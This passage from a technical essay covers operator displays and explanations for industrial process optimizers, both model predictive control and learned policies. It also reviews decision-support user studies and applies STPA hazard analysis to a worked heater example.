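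Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation simpler to operate and help people understand how it works. The argument from the task analysis is persuasive, but no published trial appears to have compared how well operators predict what MPC will do with and without the Elucidator. Such a trial would be practical. In a University of Idaho study, Vargas compared three overview displays by measuring the accuracy, workload and situation awareness of 48 experienced control room operators in sessions of about two hours each.

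Elnawawi and colleagues learned from their industry contacts that plants did not adopt the Elucidator as widely as expected. They add that many commercial packages still have the problems Guerlain's team described. *L1a Visualization Example*, a set of slides from the same university department, describes an engineer's search for a better tool. The engineer wanted only an easy way to plot several trends on one page and to find things in the model, and the Elucidator was the only solution in the literature.

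### Maps of the limits

Elnawawi and colleagues built their own tools for the catalytic cracker at Burnaby, where showing each variable's value, target and two limits takes more than 400 trend lines. One tool turns the grid of gains into a coloured map, with green for positive and red for negative. The map leaves out the sizes of the gains because they span a range of over 1,000 but are mostly close to zero, so almost all the cells would have looked the same. People also usually need to know the direction first. Users can sort the map by one MV, for instance, to list all the CVs it raises and all those it lowers.

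Their other main tool, the Dynamic Constraint Map, has a row for each variable and a column for each moment. A cell is white when the variable is free, dark blue when it is at its upper limit, and light blue when it is at its lower limit. Red marks a CV that the optimizer has given up, black marks a variable out of service, and yellow marks any other kind of constraint. The map shows the engagement pattern and the limits in one place, with the history of both. A relief operator could see, for example, that steam was free until 03:00 and has been at its upper limit since.

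To find the cause of an upset, the user first removes every variable whose colour did not change during the period. A clustering program then puts variables with similar histories in neighbouring rows. For the feed cut that began in the de-ethanizer, the first step reduced 108 variables to about 30. For the falling riser temperature, clustering put the temperature next to the pressure difference that had reached its limit, and engineers could see that the temperature left its usual limit whenever the pressure difference was at its limit.

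The first step can hide the problem that concerns Boder most. It filters out variables whose colour has stayed the same all day, including any that someone clamped three weeks ago. Elnawawi and colleagues say that users can check the removed variables later. They also reproduce an older chart that ranks MVs by how much of the time they were free, and a variable clamped for weeks would be at the bottom. But neither chart shows whether a variable is at a real equipment limit or at one that an operator has tightened. Operators would still need something like the bubble gauge to see that.

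These tools are more for engineers reviewing an event than for operators handling one. Elnawawi and colleagues collected informal feedback from plant engineers and recommend a formal usability study. *Visualizing Industrial Multivariable Control Constraints In Operations* adds that a simple graphic of the active constraints isn't always enough to explain how a large controller behaves. It suggests a plot in which every variable has its own axis, marked with its value, setpoint and limits, so that readers can see the trade-offs between constraints together.

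### What a learned policy can report

Ordinary software supplies the status of each variable, the record of who changed it, the bubble gauges and most of the constraint map, so a display can show these equally well for MPC and a learned policy. The other information the operator needs depends on what the optimizer calculates.

At each cycle, an MPC controller of the kind in the patent may calculate 60 to 120 future moves for a variable, make the first and discard the rest. A display of where steam is heading only has to show numbers the controller has already calculated. The solution also provides the list of active constraints. For "What If", the controller solves the same problem again with one limit changed.

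A typical learned policy outputs only the next move. To predict where it is taking steam, engineers have to apply that move to a simulated plant, feed the result back to the policy, and repeat. A computer can do this quickly, but simulator errors can accumulate with each repetition, so the prediction can drift away from what the plant will do. If the policy acts partly at random, the display has to show a range. MPC's predictions also depend on a model, but MPC uses that same model to choose its moves, so the displayed plan at least shows what the controller is aiming for.

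One partial remedy is to keep the predictions and compare them with what happened. If the screen shows that an hour ago the simulator predicted a rise of 4 units in steam and the actual rise was 3.8, the operator has some reason to rely on the next prediction. If steam instead fell by 2 units, the operator knows not to rely on it.

A policy also has no list of active constraints. A display can show that the bottom temperature is close to its limit while steam is rising, but the two may be unrelated. Engineers can test the connection with a counterfactual run, giving the policy the same measurements with one altered. If the policy would raise steam by the same amount with the temperature 3 degrees higher, the temperature is probably not the reason.

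The same method can show what the policy would do without control of steam, provided the policy has an input for steam's status and its training covered that case. Otherwise, the policy in the run still responds as if it controlled steam. The run is useful even then, before an operator takes back control of steam, because the policy would make the same moves on the real plant.

### Does the explanation match the calculation?

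Feature attribution, another common approach, gives each input a share of the credit for a move. It fits easily on a screen, for example as "steam +2, mainly because of the bottom temperature". But an attribution can look sensible without describing what the policy does.

Suppose a column has two temperature sensors near the bottom whose readings always matched in the training data. The policy uses only sensor 1, and raises steam by 0.5 tonnes an hour for each degree that sensor's reading falls. To explain the policy, engineers fit a simple formula to its past behaviour. Because the readings always matched, they can fit the data perfectly with a formula that adds 0.25 tonnes an hour for each degree that either reading falls. Then sensor 1 develops a fault and reads 4 degrees too low. The policy raises steam by 2 tonnes an hour, but the formula predicts an increase of only 1. An operator who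 trusted the formula would think that half of the policy's response depended on sensor 2, and would underestimate the effect of the fault.

Changing one sensor reading at a time would reveal that the policy does not use sensor 2. However, this test gives the policy combinations of readings that never occurred in training, and it may respond oddly to them. Engineers should still run the test, since it needs no operators and can rule out some bad explanations before anyone relies on them.

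Agreement with what operators believe is not evidence that an explanation is accurate. The match that Pathak and colleagues reported makes their MPC explanations easier to accept, but an attribution that matched a wrong belief would be just as easy to accept. Likewise, the rationale written by Rosenthal's language model may be a sensible reason for the new target without being what produced it.

Designers can avoid a gap between the explanation and what the controller does by making the explanation part of the controller. For example, a plant can run a set of linear policies distilled from a neural network, so that operators see the same weights that calculate the moves. If the network still controls the plant and the linear version only describes it, the weights are an approximation, and they may be least accurate in the rare patterns where operators most need them.

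*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lies somewhere in between. It advises operators during faults by combining two programs. One is a dynamic influence diagram, a model of causes, probabilities and costs that the researchers built from the plant's physical equations. It identifies the fault, predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and chooses the action with the best expected result. It recommends a range, which in one scenario was a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The other program, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, then picks an exact value, which was 5.6 in that scenario. If the policy's value falls outside the range, the system uses the diagram's recommendation.

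An engineer can use the diagram to trace the reasons the system used to set the range. Nothing explains why the flow should be 5.6 and not 4.8, but the range limits how much that matters. A learned optimizer for many MVs could use a similar arrangement, with an understandable program setting narrow ranges and a policy choosing within them. Building such a program for a whole plant would be much harder. Even for their simulated plant, Mietkiewicz and colleagues modeled only the parts their scenarios needed.

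### Advice on a simulated plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested the system with 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. Each handled the same three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In two, a tank was losing pressure because of a problem with its nitrogen supply, and in the third, the reactor's cooling had malfunctioned. Twenty-three participants worked without the AI's advice and 25 with it.

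Participants with advice reacted and recovered better in both nitrogen faults. The difference was not significant in the cooling fault, which was the most complex. The researchers also asked short questions during each run to measure situation awareness, and the group with advice scored significantly lower overall. The researchers suggest that people relied on the advice, while those who had to work through the written procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

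Participants rated their own situation awareness after each run, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The students with advice apparently didn't notice that they understood less, much as the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment didn't know about the gaps in their knowledge. If a plant introduced such a system and then asked operators whether they still felt they understood the process, their answers could easily be reassuring but wrong.

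The evidence that advice reduced workload is limited. Participants with advice were less frustrated, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 41 participants, found that pupils were 5 to 9 percent smaller in the group with advice while a critical alarm was active (p = 0.003). Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so the researchers take this as a sign of lower cognitive load. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating were not significant. Each person contributed up to three runs, and the analysis seems to treat these as independent, which would make the p-value too small. Even if mental effort did fall, it may be because participants had stopped thinking about the process, which would fit the lower awareness scores.

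*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a study with 47 participants, doesn't settle the matter. Its abstract reports increased situation awareness, but its introduction warns that awareness may fall and that people may rely on the system too much. All three papers use the same simulator and the same kinds of fault, and they probably share many participants, so they should count as one experiment.

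Experienced operators may react differently. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examine a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects people. Researchers usually predict that more automation will improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also reduce situation awareness. Only four of the experiments included anyone other than students, and those four show little sign of this pattern. Jamieson, who helped design the Elucidator, and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. They compared four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. Performance and workload showed no consistent trend, and situation awareness rose with the level of automation (partial η² = 0.30, a large effect).

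These five studies make it unwise to assume that the results from students in Mietkiewicz's experiment would apply to operators with ten years on the same unit. But five studies with very different tasks are too few to establish much of a pattern, and one experiment can't show that automation generally helps experts.

The type of help may matter as much as the user's experience. The students' panel showed which fault had occurred and what to do, so they could follow the advice without working anything out. A display that shows where the optimizer is taking steam, and which limit is causing this, leaves the decision to the operator, so it might harm awareness less. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of display on the same plant.

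### Always visible or on request

An operator who wrongly believes the optimizer controls steam has no reason to open another page to check. The display should therefore always show the status of each variable, any tightened limits and any CVs the optimizer has given up. Showing them constantly won't be enough, since pilots failed to check about 40 percent of mode changes on a display that was always in front of them. Changes that nobody commanded also need a signal that stays on until someone acknowledges it.

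Summarizing the pattern as a level of automation, such as "6 of 8 variables on", saves space but doesn't show which variables the optimizer controls. That label fits 28 different patterns, and the optimizer may move steam up in one of them and down in another. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar problem in aviation. Several airlines defined levels of automation for the cockpit, then gave up the rigid definitions because pilots can select the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in many combinations that don't form a single scale.

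Reasons and alternatives are better suited to display on request, because there are too many to show at once and an operator who asks for them is probably ready to think about them. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend their system mainly for times when operators are too rushed to use ordinary procedures, and suggest adding a "What If" view so that operators can see the consequences of its advice before following it. Permanently displaying extra information may hurt as well as help, since the US Army aviators' comprehension was somewhat lower with the more detailed display.

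Explaining only on request doesn't help in an emergency, when operators have no time to ask, or when an operator is mistakenly sure of the answer. A third option is to explain when an operator presses the switch for a variable, since expectations are most likely to be wrong just after a variable is switched. The software could show the predicted moves of all the other variables before asking for confirmation, so the operator wouldn't have to know that there is anything to ask. An emergency stop should skip this step.

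### One screen for the heater

The heater needs only a small screen. Suppose it is 14:20, ten minutes after the colleague switched waste heat off, and the optimizer is partway through its response. The main part of the screen is always visible and could look like this.

| Variable | Controlled by | Now | Operators' limits | Heading for | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | Operator | 0 | −5 to 5 | 0 | Switched off at 14:10, leaking valve |
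| Steam | Optimizer, free to move | 1.5 | −5 to 5 | 4 | Switched on at 06:05 |
| Feed | Optimizer, free to move | 0.7 | −5 to 2 | 2, its upper limit | Upper limit cut from 3 to 2 at 09:15 |

Each row would also have a bubble gauge, and the last column would include the name of the person or program responsible. The feed's gauge would show the operators' upper limit at 2 and the engineers' at 3, so anyone could see that the limit had been tightened and ask about it.

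The first line of text under the table gives the reason for the current moves: "Raising feed to its limit. Steam is rising to heat it." The second gives the next change in the optimizer's behaviour: "After settling, steam can cover the loss of 1 more unit of heat. Beyond that, feed falls by 0.5 for each unit lost." An operator who reads the second line knows in advance that, for example, a feed cut during a rainstorm would be normal.

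The display can show the value of relaxing a limit with one touch. Here, each unit increase in the feed limit is worth 4 after the cost of the extra steam, up to a feed of 2.5, where steam reaches its own limit. The operator may have had a good reason for the cut at 09:15, but this figure gives the next shift a reason to check whether it still applies.

When the valve is fixed and the operator presses the switch to return waste heat, a preview appears: "Waste heat rises from 0 to 5. Steam falls from 4 to −1. Feed stays at 2." The operator can then confirm or cancel. Without the preview, a five-unit fall in steam might look like a fault, and the operator might switch steam off.

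If a learned policy ran the heater, the first four columns and the last would stay the same. The "heading for" column would come from a simulator, and the screen would show next to each prediction how far off earlier predictions had been. The line of reasons would show reasons only if counterfactual runs supported them, and would otherwise read "reason unknown". The screen would also need a line stating whether the designers had tested the policy with waste heat off. If they hadn't, the operator should see that before confirming the switch, while it is still easy to take back the other two variables.

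## STPA: the operator as a controller of the optimizer

Designers can add a warning to the heater's screen only if someone has already thought of the mistake it should prevent. Hazard analysis is an organized search for such mistakes, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a form of it that treats both people and software as controllers. It is based on the premise that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because a controller gives a wrong command or fails to give a right one. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software chose another missile, as it was designed to do, and fired a live one. An optimizer does something similar when it loses control of one variable and moves another instead.

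STPA has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, list the commands that could cause a hazard, and look for reasons a controller might give those commands.

### Cleaning the heat exchanger

The heater from the earlier examples can serve for a whole analysis. Its waste heat arrives through a heat exchanger that fitters occasionally have to clean. Before the cleaning, the optimizer controls all three variables and has settled with waste heat at 5, steam at −1 and feed at 2, all measured as changes from the original values. The operator switches waste heat off and asks the fitters to route the hot fluid around the exchanger. Waste heat then falls to −5, which in this example means there is none.

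The optimizer is a learned policy that receives each variable's status and value. It still controls steam and feed, and its best response is to raise steam to its limit of 5 and cut feed to 0. The heater then has exactly enough heat, with no steam in reserve.

The losses to prevent are injury, damaged equipment and lost production. A hazard, in STPA, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The heater has three:

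- The feed is too cold when it reaches the reactor downstream.
- Hot fluid reaches people who are working on the plant.
- The feed is lower than the available heat allows.

The list omits a stuck steam valve because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping causes out of this step, since analysts who start from particular broken parts tend to overlook everything else.

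The second step is the control structure, a diagram in which each controller is drawn above what it commands. On the heater, the operator is at the top. The operator can tell the optimizer to take a variable, release one or stay within a new limit. The operator can also directly command the flow controller of any variable the optimizer is not controlling, and can instruct the fitters by radio. The optimizer sends setpoints to the steam and feed controllers, which move the valves.

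Feedback returns by separate paths. The sensors send flow and temperature readings to both the optimizer and the operator. The optimizer's software shows the operator the status of each variable, and the fitters tell the operator about the exchanger. An airliner has a similar arrangement. A diagram by Thomas (2018) includes commands to switch the autopilot on or off, choose its modes and set its targets.

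Drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw. Here, no line runs from the fitters to the optimizer, so if the operator forgets to switch waste heat off, the optimizer gets no direct signal that the exchanger is out of service.

### Why the operator needs two models

Every controller in the diagram acts on a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. An automated controller needs a model of the plant. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a human supervisor needs both a model of the plant and a model of how the automation behaves.

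During the cleaning, the operator's model of the plant should include the facts that the exchanger is out of service, that each unit of feed needs two units of heat, and that steam can't rise above 5. Their model of the automation should include the facts that waste heat is off and that the policy will raise steam before it cuts the feed. The operator updates the two models from different feedback, so one can be wrong while the other is right.

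An operator who understood only the plant would know that the heater was about to lose 10 units of heat, but not that the policy was about to raise steam in response. They might take steam control away from the optimizer and raise it by hand. An operator who understood only the automation would know that the policy replaces missing heat with steam. But if nobody had told them that the fitters had started, they might mistake a sudden six-unit rise in steam for a fault.

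The optimizer's information can also be wrong. Suppose the software correctly reports that waste heat is off but gives its value as 0 instead of −5. The policy would then set steam to 4 and feed to 2, leaving the heater five units short of heat. Rodriguez and colleagues add that when several people and machines share control, their models must also agree with one another. Here the operator knows the true value but can't correct the policy's wrong one unless the screen shows which value the policy is using.

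### Three commands, four ways to go wrong

The third step in STPA is to look for unsafe control actions. There are four cases: the operator doesn't give a command that is needed, gives one that causes a hazard, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or keeps it going too long. A command is rarely unsafe in itself, so each entry in the table must state the context that makes it unsafe. The table covers three of the operator's commands, with the resulting hazard in brackets.

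| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enable | Operator leaves waste heat off after the cleaning (feed too low) | Operator enables waste heat while the exchanger is out of service (cold feed, hot fluid near people) | Operator enables waste heat before the clean exchanger has warmed up (cold feed) | Does not apply |
| Disable | Operator leaves waste heat on during the cleaning (cold feed, hot fluid near people) | Operator disables steam and feed as well, while waste heat is falling (cold feed) | Operator disables waste heat after the fitters have started (cold feed, hot fluid near people) | Does not apply |
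| Change a limit | Operator does not lower steam's upper limit when the boiler loses capacity (cold feed) | Operator raises the feed's lower limit to 1 during the cleaning (cold feed) | Operator restores steam's upper limit before the boiler has recovered (cold feed) | Operator keeps a temporary cap on steam after the boiler has recovered (feed too low) |

Enabling and disabling have no duration because each is a single press of a button. If waste heat stays off for too long, the table lists that as an enable command not given. A limit stays in force until someone changes it, so the last column applies to it.

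Some of these commands would be worse than they look. If the operator enables waste heat too soon, the policy plans for 5 units of it, cuts steam by 6 and raises the feed by 2. None of the waste heat arrives, and the heater is 10 units short until the policy reacts to the falling temperature. A worried operator might also disable steam and feed along with waste heat, which amounts to switching the whole optimizer off. If that happens just as the fitters start, steam and feed stay where they were and the heater is again 10 units short.

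Leveson and Thomas would keep those entries even if fitters lock the valves before opening an exchanger, so that no command could send hot fluid to the fitters. STPA is a worst-case method, and a safeguard may be missing or may fail. They also insist that the context describe the true state of the plant. "Operator enables waste heat, believing that the cleaning is over" doesn't belong in the table, because the belief is a cause, and STPA identifies causes in the next step.

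### One limit, four explanations

The fourth step is to ask why a competent person would give an unsafe command. Suppose the reactor downstream is running short, and the operator raises the feed's lower limit to 1. On most days this would have no effect, because the optimizer already runs the feed at 2. During the cleaning, however, the policy's output for the feed is 0. The software raises it to 1 to meet the limit, which leaves the heater two units short of heat.

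The screen may not show that the optimizer is not controlling waste heat. If there is one green lamp for the whole optimizer, it stays lit because the optimizer still controls steam and feed. The operator assumes the optimizer can add up to 10 units of waste heat, and the command is sensible on that assumption.

The operator can also misread a status that is displayed. For example, the screen shows waste heat in grey at the bottom of its range. Grey means the optimizer doesn't control the variable, but the operator thinks the optimizer has turned waste heat down because it isn't needed and will turn it up again when the feed rises.

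A third operator knows that waste heat is off, the exchanger is out of service and steam is at its limit, but believes the optimizer rejects any limit it can't meet. That might be true of an MPC whose engineers had ranked the heat margin above the feed limit. On this heater, the software applies the operator's limits after the policy has chosen its moves, so the feed limit takes priority over the heat margin.

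In the last explanation, the night operator switched waste heat off at 05:40, and the day operator took over at 06:00. The screen correctly shows the day operator that waste heat is off in the optimizer. But the day operator remembers that it was also off all last week because of a bad flow meter, while the exchanger worked normally. The day operator therefore wrongly assumes that the exchanger is working now, and plans to open the waste heat valve by hand if the feed needs more heat.

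Thomas (2020) does the same for a pilot who pitched the nose up at low airspeed, in circumstances matching those of Asiana 214. The pilot believed that thrust was increasing or would increase, and that both flight directors were off. Thomas traces these beliefs to missing feedback. Nothing showed the pilot the state of the other pilot's flight director, and the pilot could not tell whether the autothrottle would leave HOLD mode until it failed to do so.

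A correct decision can also lead to an unsafe state. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume their previous command worked. If the operator realizes the mistake and types 0, but the optimizer never receives it, the limit stays at 1 and the operator stops worrying about the limit.

### Requirements that someone can test

Analysts can turn each unsafe command into a rule by reversing it. For example, the operator must not raise the lower feed limit above what the available heat can warm. Programmers can build such a rule into software, but for an operator it is only an instruction, and none of the four operators above thought they were breaking it. The explanations are more useful because each one suggests a change that engineers can make and test.

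| Cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Status not shown | The display always shows the status of every variable | Switch waste heat off unannounced in a simulator. Operators must name the change before they next alter a limit |
| Status misread | "Off" and "turned down by the optimizer" differ in wording as well as colour | Show each version briefly. Operators must say whether the optimizer can raise waste heat |
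| Wrong belief about behaviour | The software checks each new limit against the heat available | Try limits in all eight on/off patterns. During the cleaning, it must accept a lower feed limit of 0 and challenge 1 |
| Wrong belief about behaviour | Operators practise with waste heat off | Operators predict which way steam and feed will move, including in patterns they haven't practised |
| Change by the previous shift | The new operator acknowledges every disabled variable, with the time and reason, before changing a limit | Change a limit without acknowledging them. The software must show the list first |

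The software requirements are easier to verify than the human ones. The heater has eight patterns, and a program can try many limits in each. But if 20 operators take a test and none makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Having the software catch a mistake is therefore usually better than relying on operators not to make it.

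But a check can also block a change the operator needs. In an emergency, an operator may want more feed even if it is cold, perhaps to keep a pump from running dry. The software should probably ask the operator to confirm an impossible limit and record the reason, instead of refusing it.

The limit check uses only the heat balance, so a limit can pass even if a learned policy doesn't respond to it safely. During the cleaning, a lower feed limit of 0 is achievable only if the policy raises steam to 5. Engineers would have to run the policy in a simulator to find out whether it does.

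### What the extensions add

Analysts using basic STPA must explain wrong beliefs, but the method includes little guidance on human behaviour. Researchers at MIT have developed several extensions, each adding questions about the heater.

Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) added two causes to the analysis of human controllers. The first is that a person detects or interprets feedback wrongly, as the operator did who misread the grey value. The second is "inappropriate affordance of action", which roughly means that the design invites a wrong action. If the box for the feed limit is next to the low feed reading and the exchanger's status is two screens away, typing a higher limit is the easiest thing to do. Thornberry reanalysed a proposed air traffic procedure with these additions and found causes that the earlier STPA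 had not included.

Megan France's extension of STPA, *Engineering for Humans*, divides the operator's beliefs into those about the state of the process, its behaviour and its environment. The analyst then examines how each belief formed and how the person chose an action. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), a joint General Motors and MIT team that included France, used the method in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* to study a driver who doesn't brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may not have noticed that the system switched itself off, or may have noticed without understanding the change.

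Green and colleagues also consider a driver who has no false beliefs. The driver knows that the system is on and hasn't reacted to an obstacle in the way, but may be waiting for the system to act, may not know that the brake pedal still works, or may try to switch the system off instead of braking. A heater operator who sees the feed go cold could make the last mistake by switching the optimizer off when cutting the feed would have solved the problem sooner.

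The project compared four designs that automated progressively more of the parking. The first only steered, the second also braked, the third also changed gear and accelerated, and the fourth also watched for obstacles. The analysis listed 5 unsafe commands that the computer could give in the first design, 13 in the second, and 28 in each of the last two. The number for the driver barely changed, at 42, 41, 38 and 44. These are counts of possible unsafe commands, so they don't show how often drivers would go wrong. They do suggest that giving an optimizer more variables won't necessarily leave operators with fewer ways to make a mistake.

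France, in *Engineering for humans* (2017), presents the extension as a way to understand why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate at the time. France and Thomas, in *Engineering for Humans* (2017), apply it to pilots recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the crash of Air France 447.

Bishop and colleagues concentrate on mode confusion and use the Boeing 777 autopilot as their example. In practice, their version improves on the list of six design features by turning possible confusion into requirements for feedback.

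All these extensions examine one human controller at a time. A partly enabled optimizer also creates dangers that depend on what two controllers do together. Suppose the operator controls the feed, the optimizer controls steam, and the plant loses four units of heat. Either raising steam by four or cutting the feed by two would solve the problem. If the operator waits and the optimizer acts, the heater is safe. If both wait, the heater is four units short, and if both act, the plant wastes steam and loses feed unnecessarily. The entry "operator does not cut the feed" therefore can't be classed as safe or unsafe without knowing what the optimizer does.

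*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) lists the combinations of commands that controllers can give or withhold. Two controllers that share the same two commands produce 16 combinations, and analysts ask in what context each would be unsafe. They then do the same for the order in which commands start and end. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) develops this into a full method for finding gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority.

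All four could occur with the heater's steam. There is a gap if steam sheds and neither the operator nor the optimizer is adjusting it. Authority overlaps if both send setpoints to the same flow controller. A transfer is dangerous if control of steam passes from one to the other halfway through a correction. In a mismatch, the operator thinks the optimizer is controlling steam while the software has assigned it to the operator. Of the extensions, this one fits partial engagement best, because switching a variable on or off transfers authority over it. Kopeikin applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had missed. A second analysis of any system may find something new, though, so this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method.

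Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, aims instead to help analysts who lack training in human factors. The thesis provides templates for loss scenarios and extends France's work to the managers and organizations above the operator. Its case study is over-the-counter medical tests in the United States. In a plant, the same approach would cover the manager who schedules the cleaning for a day when the reactor needs extra feed, or the engineer who installs a retrained policy without telling the night shift.

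### Does STPA find what other methods miss?

The usual hazard analysis in process plants is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the design and asks what would happen if conditions deviated from normal, for example if a pipe had no flow. According to a 2022 column in Water Online, STPA can also cover maintenance, start-up and responses to abnormal situations, which are typically outside a HAZOP's scope. Cleaning the exchanger is one example.

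The best comparison of STPA with HAZOP in a process plant comes from a fertilizer works, described by Leveson (2026) in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. A qualified team did a HAZOP of the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before start-up and recommended 436 actions. After start-up, the plant had a hydrogen fire. The team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when another unit, the methanator, tripped. Experienced STPA analysts then studied the same system, using only information from before start-up and knowing nothing of the fire. They anticipated its causes and the corrections with less than half the people and less than half the time.

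The two methods also differed in their findings about operators. The HAZOP did not adequately cover wrong assumptions that operators might make about the automation, missing feedback, conflicting commands from several controllers, automatic mode changes, or an automatic trip that works in all but one case. All of these would matter for a partly enabled optimizer.

This is encouraging, but the comparison is biased toward STPA because the HAZOP had already missed the incident, so STPA could only do as well or better on it. A fairer trial would have new teams apply both methods to several plants, including some where the HAZOP had caught the problem. It would also count each method's useless warnings, since a method can catch more problems just by issuing more warnings.

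Leveson, who originated the theory behind STPA and so is not a neutral judge, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with other methods exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses probably bias the results against STPA, since HAZOP teams are usually experts and STPA teams are often beginners. No published comparison appears to have involved an optimizer, learned or not, with variables that operators can switch individually.

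### Objections

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. The heater table has ten entries, and a real plant would have hundreds, so engineers have to decide what to fix first. They can rank entries by the severity of the loss, but not by likelihood, such as whether operators are more likely to misread a grey number or forget a handover note. Leveson and Thomas reply that the usual probability calculations assume random failures, and that software and people don't fail randomly. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted one venting in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

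One bad estimate isn't a reason to stop quantifying human error, and some errors are easy to count. Researchers have measured how often pilots fail to check a mode change, and a plant with a simulator could do the same for its operators. The plant could reasonably use STPA to find the mistakes and simulator trials to rank those that involve noticing or predicting something. Trials would be less useful for rare combinations of events, such as a cleaning, a boiler fault and a shift change on the same morning.

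The results also depend on who does the analysis. Harrington warns that analysts without expertise in human factors may miss important interactions. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe command (the columns of the table) "provably complete", but there is no proof that the analysts have thought of every context or cause.

According to Leveson, operators at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands were warming a reactor after a change of catalyst before the 2014 explosion there. They thought it was starting up too slowly and added heat, partly because their screens didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. STPA would have had a good chance of finding that missing feedback. But the operators and the designers all believed that the liquid could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, and nobody repeated them when the catalyst's composition changed.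 Analysts who shared the belief would probably have left the runaway reaction out of their scenarios.

With a learned optimizer, analysts may write down "the policy cuts the feed when steam runs out", and engineers may later retrain the policy so that this is no longer true. The analysis should therefore list every assumption about the policy's behaviour and a simulator test for each, and engineers should repeat those tests after each retraining.

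A third objection is that people don't think the way the diagrams suggest. The method treats an operator as a set of beliefs and a procedure for choosing commands. The three pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle had the right belief about how it worked but didn't use it. France's extension allows for such cases by examining how people choose actions, but it can't predict when they will happen. Rodriguez and colleagues take a modest but practical approach that avoids the problem. They compare what the automation does with what users expect of it, based on manuals and training, and don't try to model thought. For finding design faults, the method's model of the operator may only need to lead analysts to the right questions.

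The number of engagement patterns is the hardest problem for a large optimizer. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* builds contexts from combinations of the things a controller needs to know. For a train door, these are the train's position and motion, the door's position, whether someone is in the doorway and whether there is an emergency. With three or four possible values for each, including "unknown", there are 324 combinations. If an operator and an optimizer could each give or withhold a command for all of 30 MVs, there would be more than a billion billion combinations of the kind Kopeikin studies.

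Analysts don't need a separate entry for every pattern. The single entry "Operator raises the feed's lower limit above what the available heat can warm" covers every pattern in which heat is short, whether the cause is the exchanger, the boiler or a forgotten cap on steam. This works because a hazard depends on the plant, and many patterns leave the plant with the same problem. Kopeikin's algorithm also relies on abstraction to keep the number of combinations manageable.

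Grouping patterns is safer with MPC than with a learned policy, because engineers can calculate MPC's response for a whole group. A learned policy might respond well when the exchanger is out of service and badly when the boiler is down, even if both cause the same shortage of heat. The groups still show analysts which commands are dangerous, but engineers have to test the policy on several patterns from each group, starting with those operators are most likely to create.
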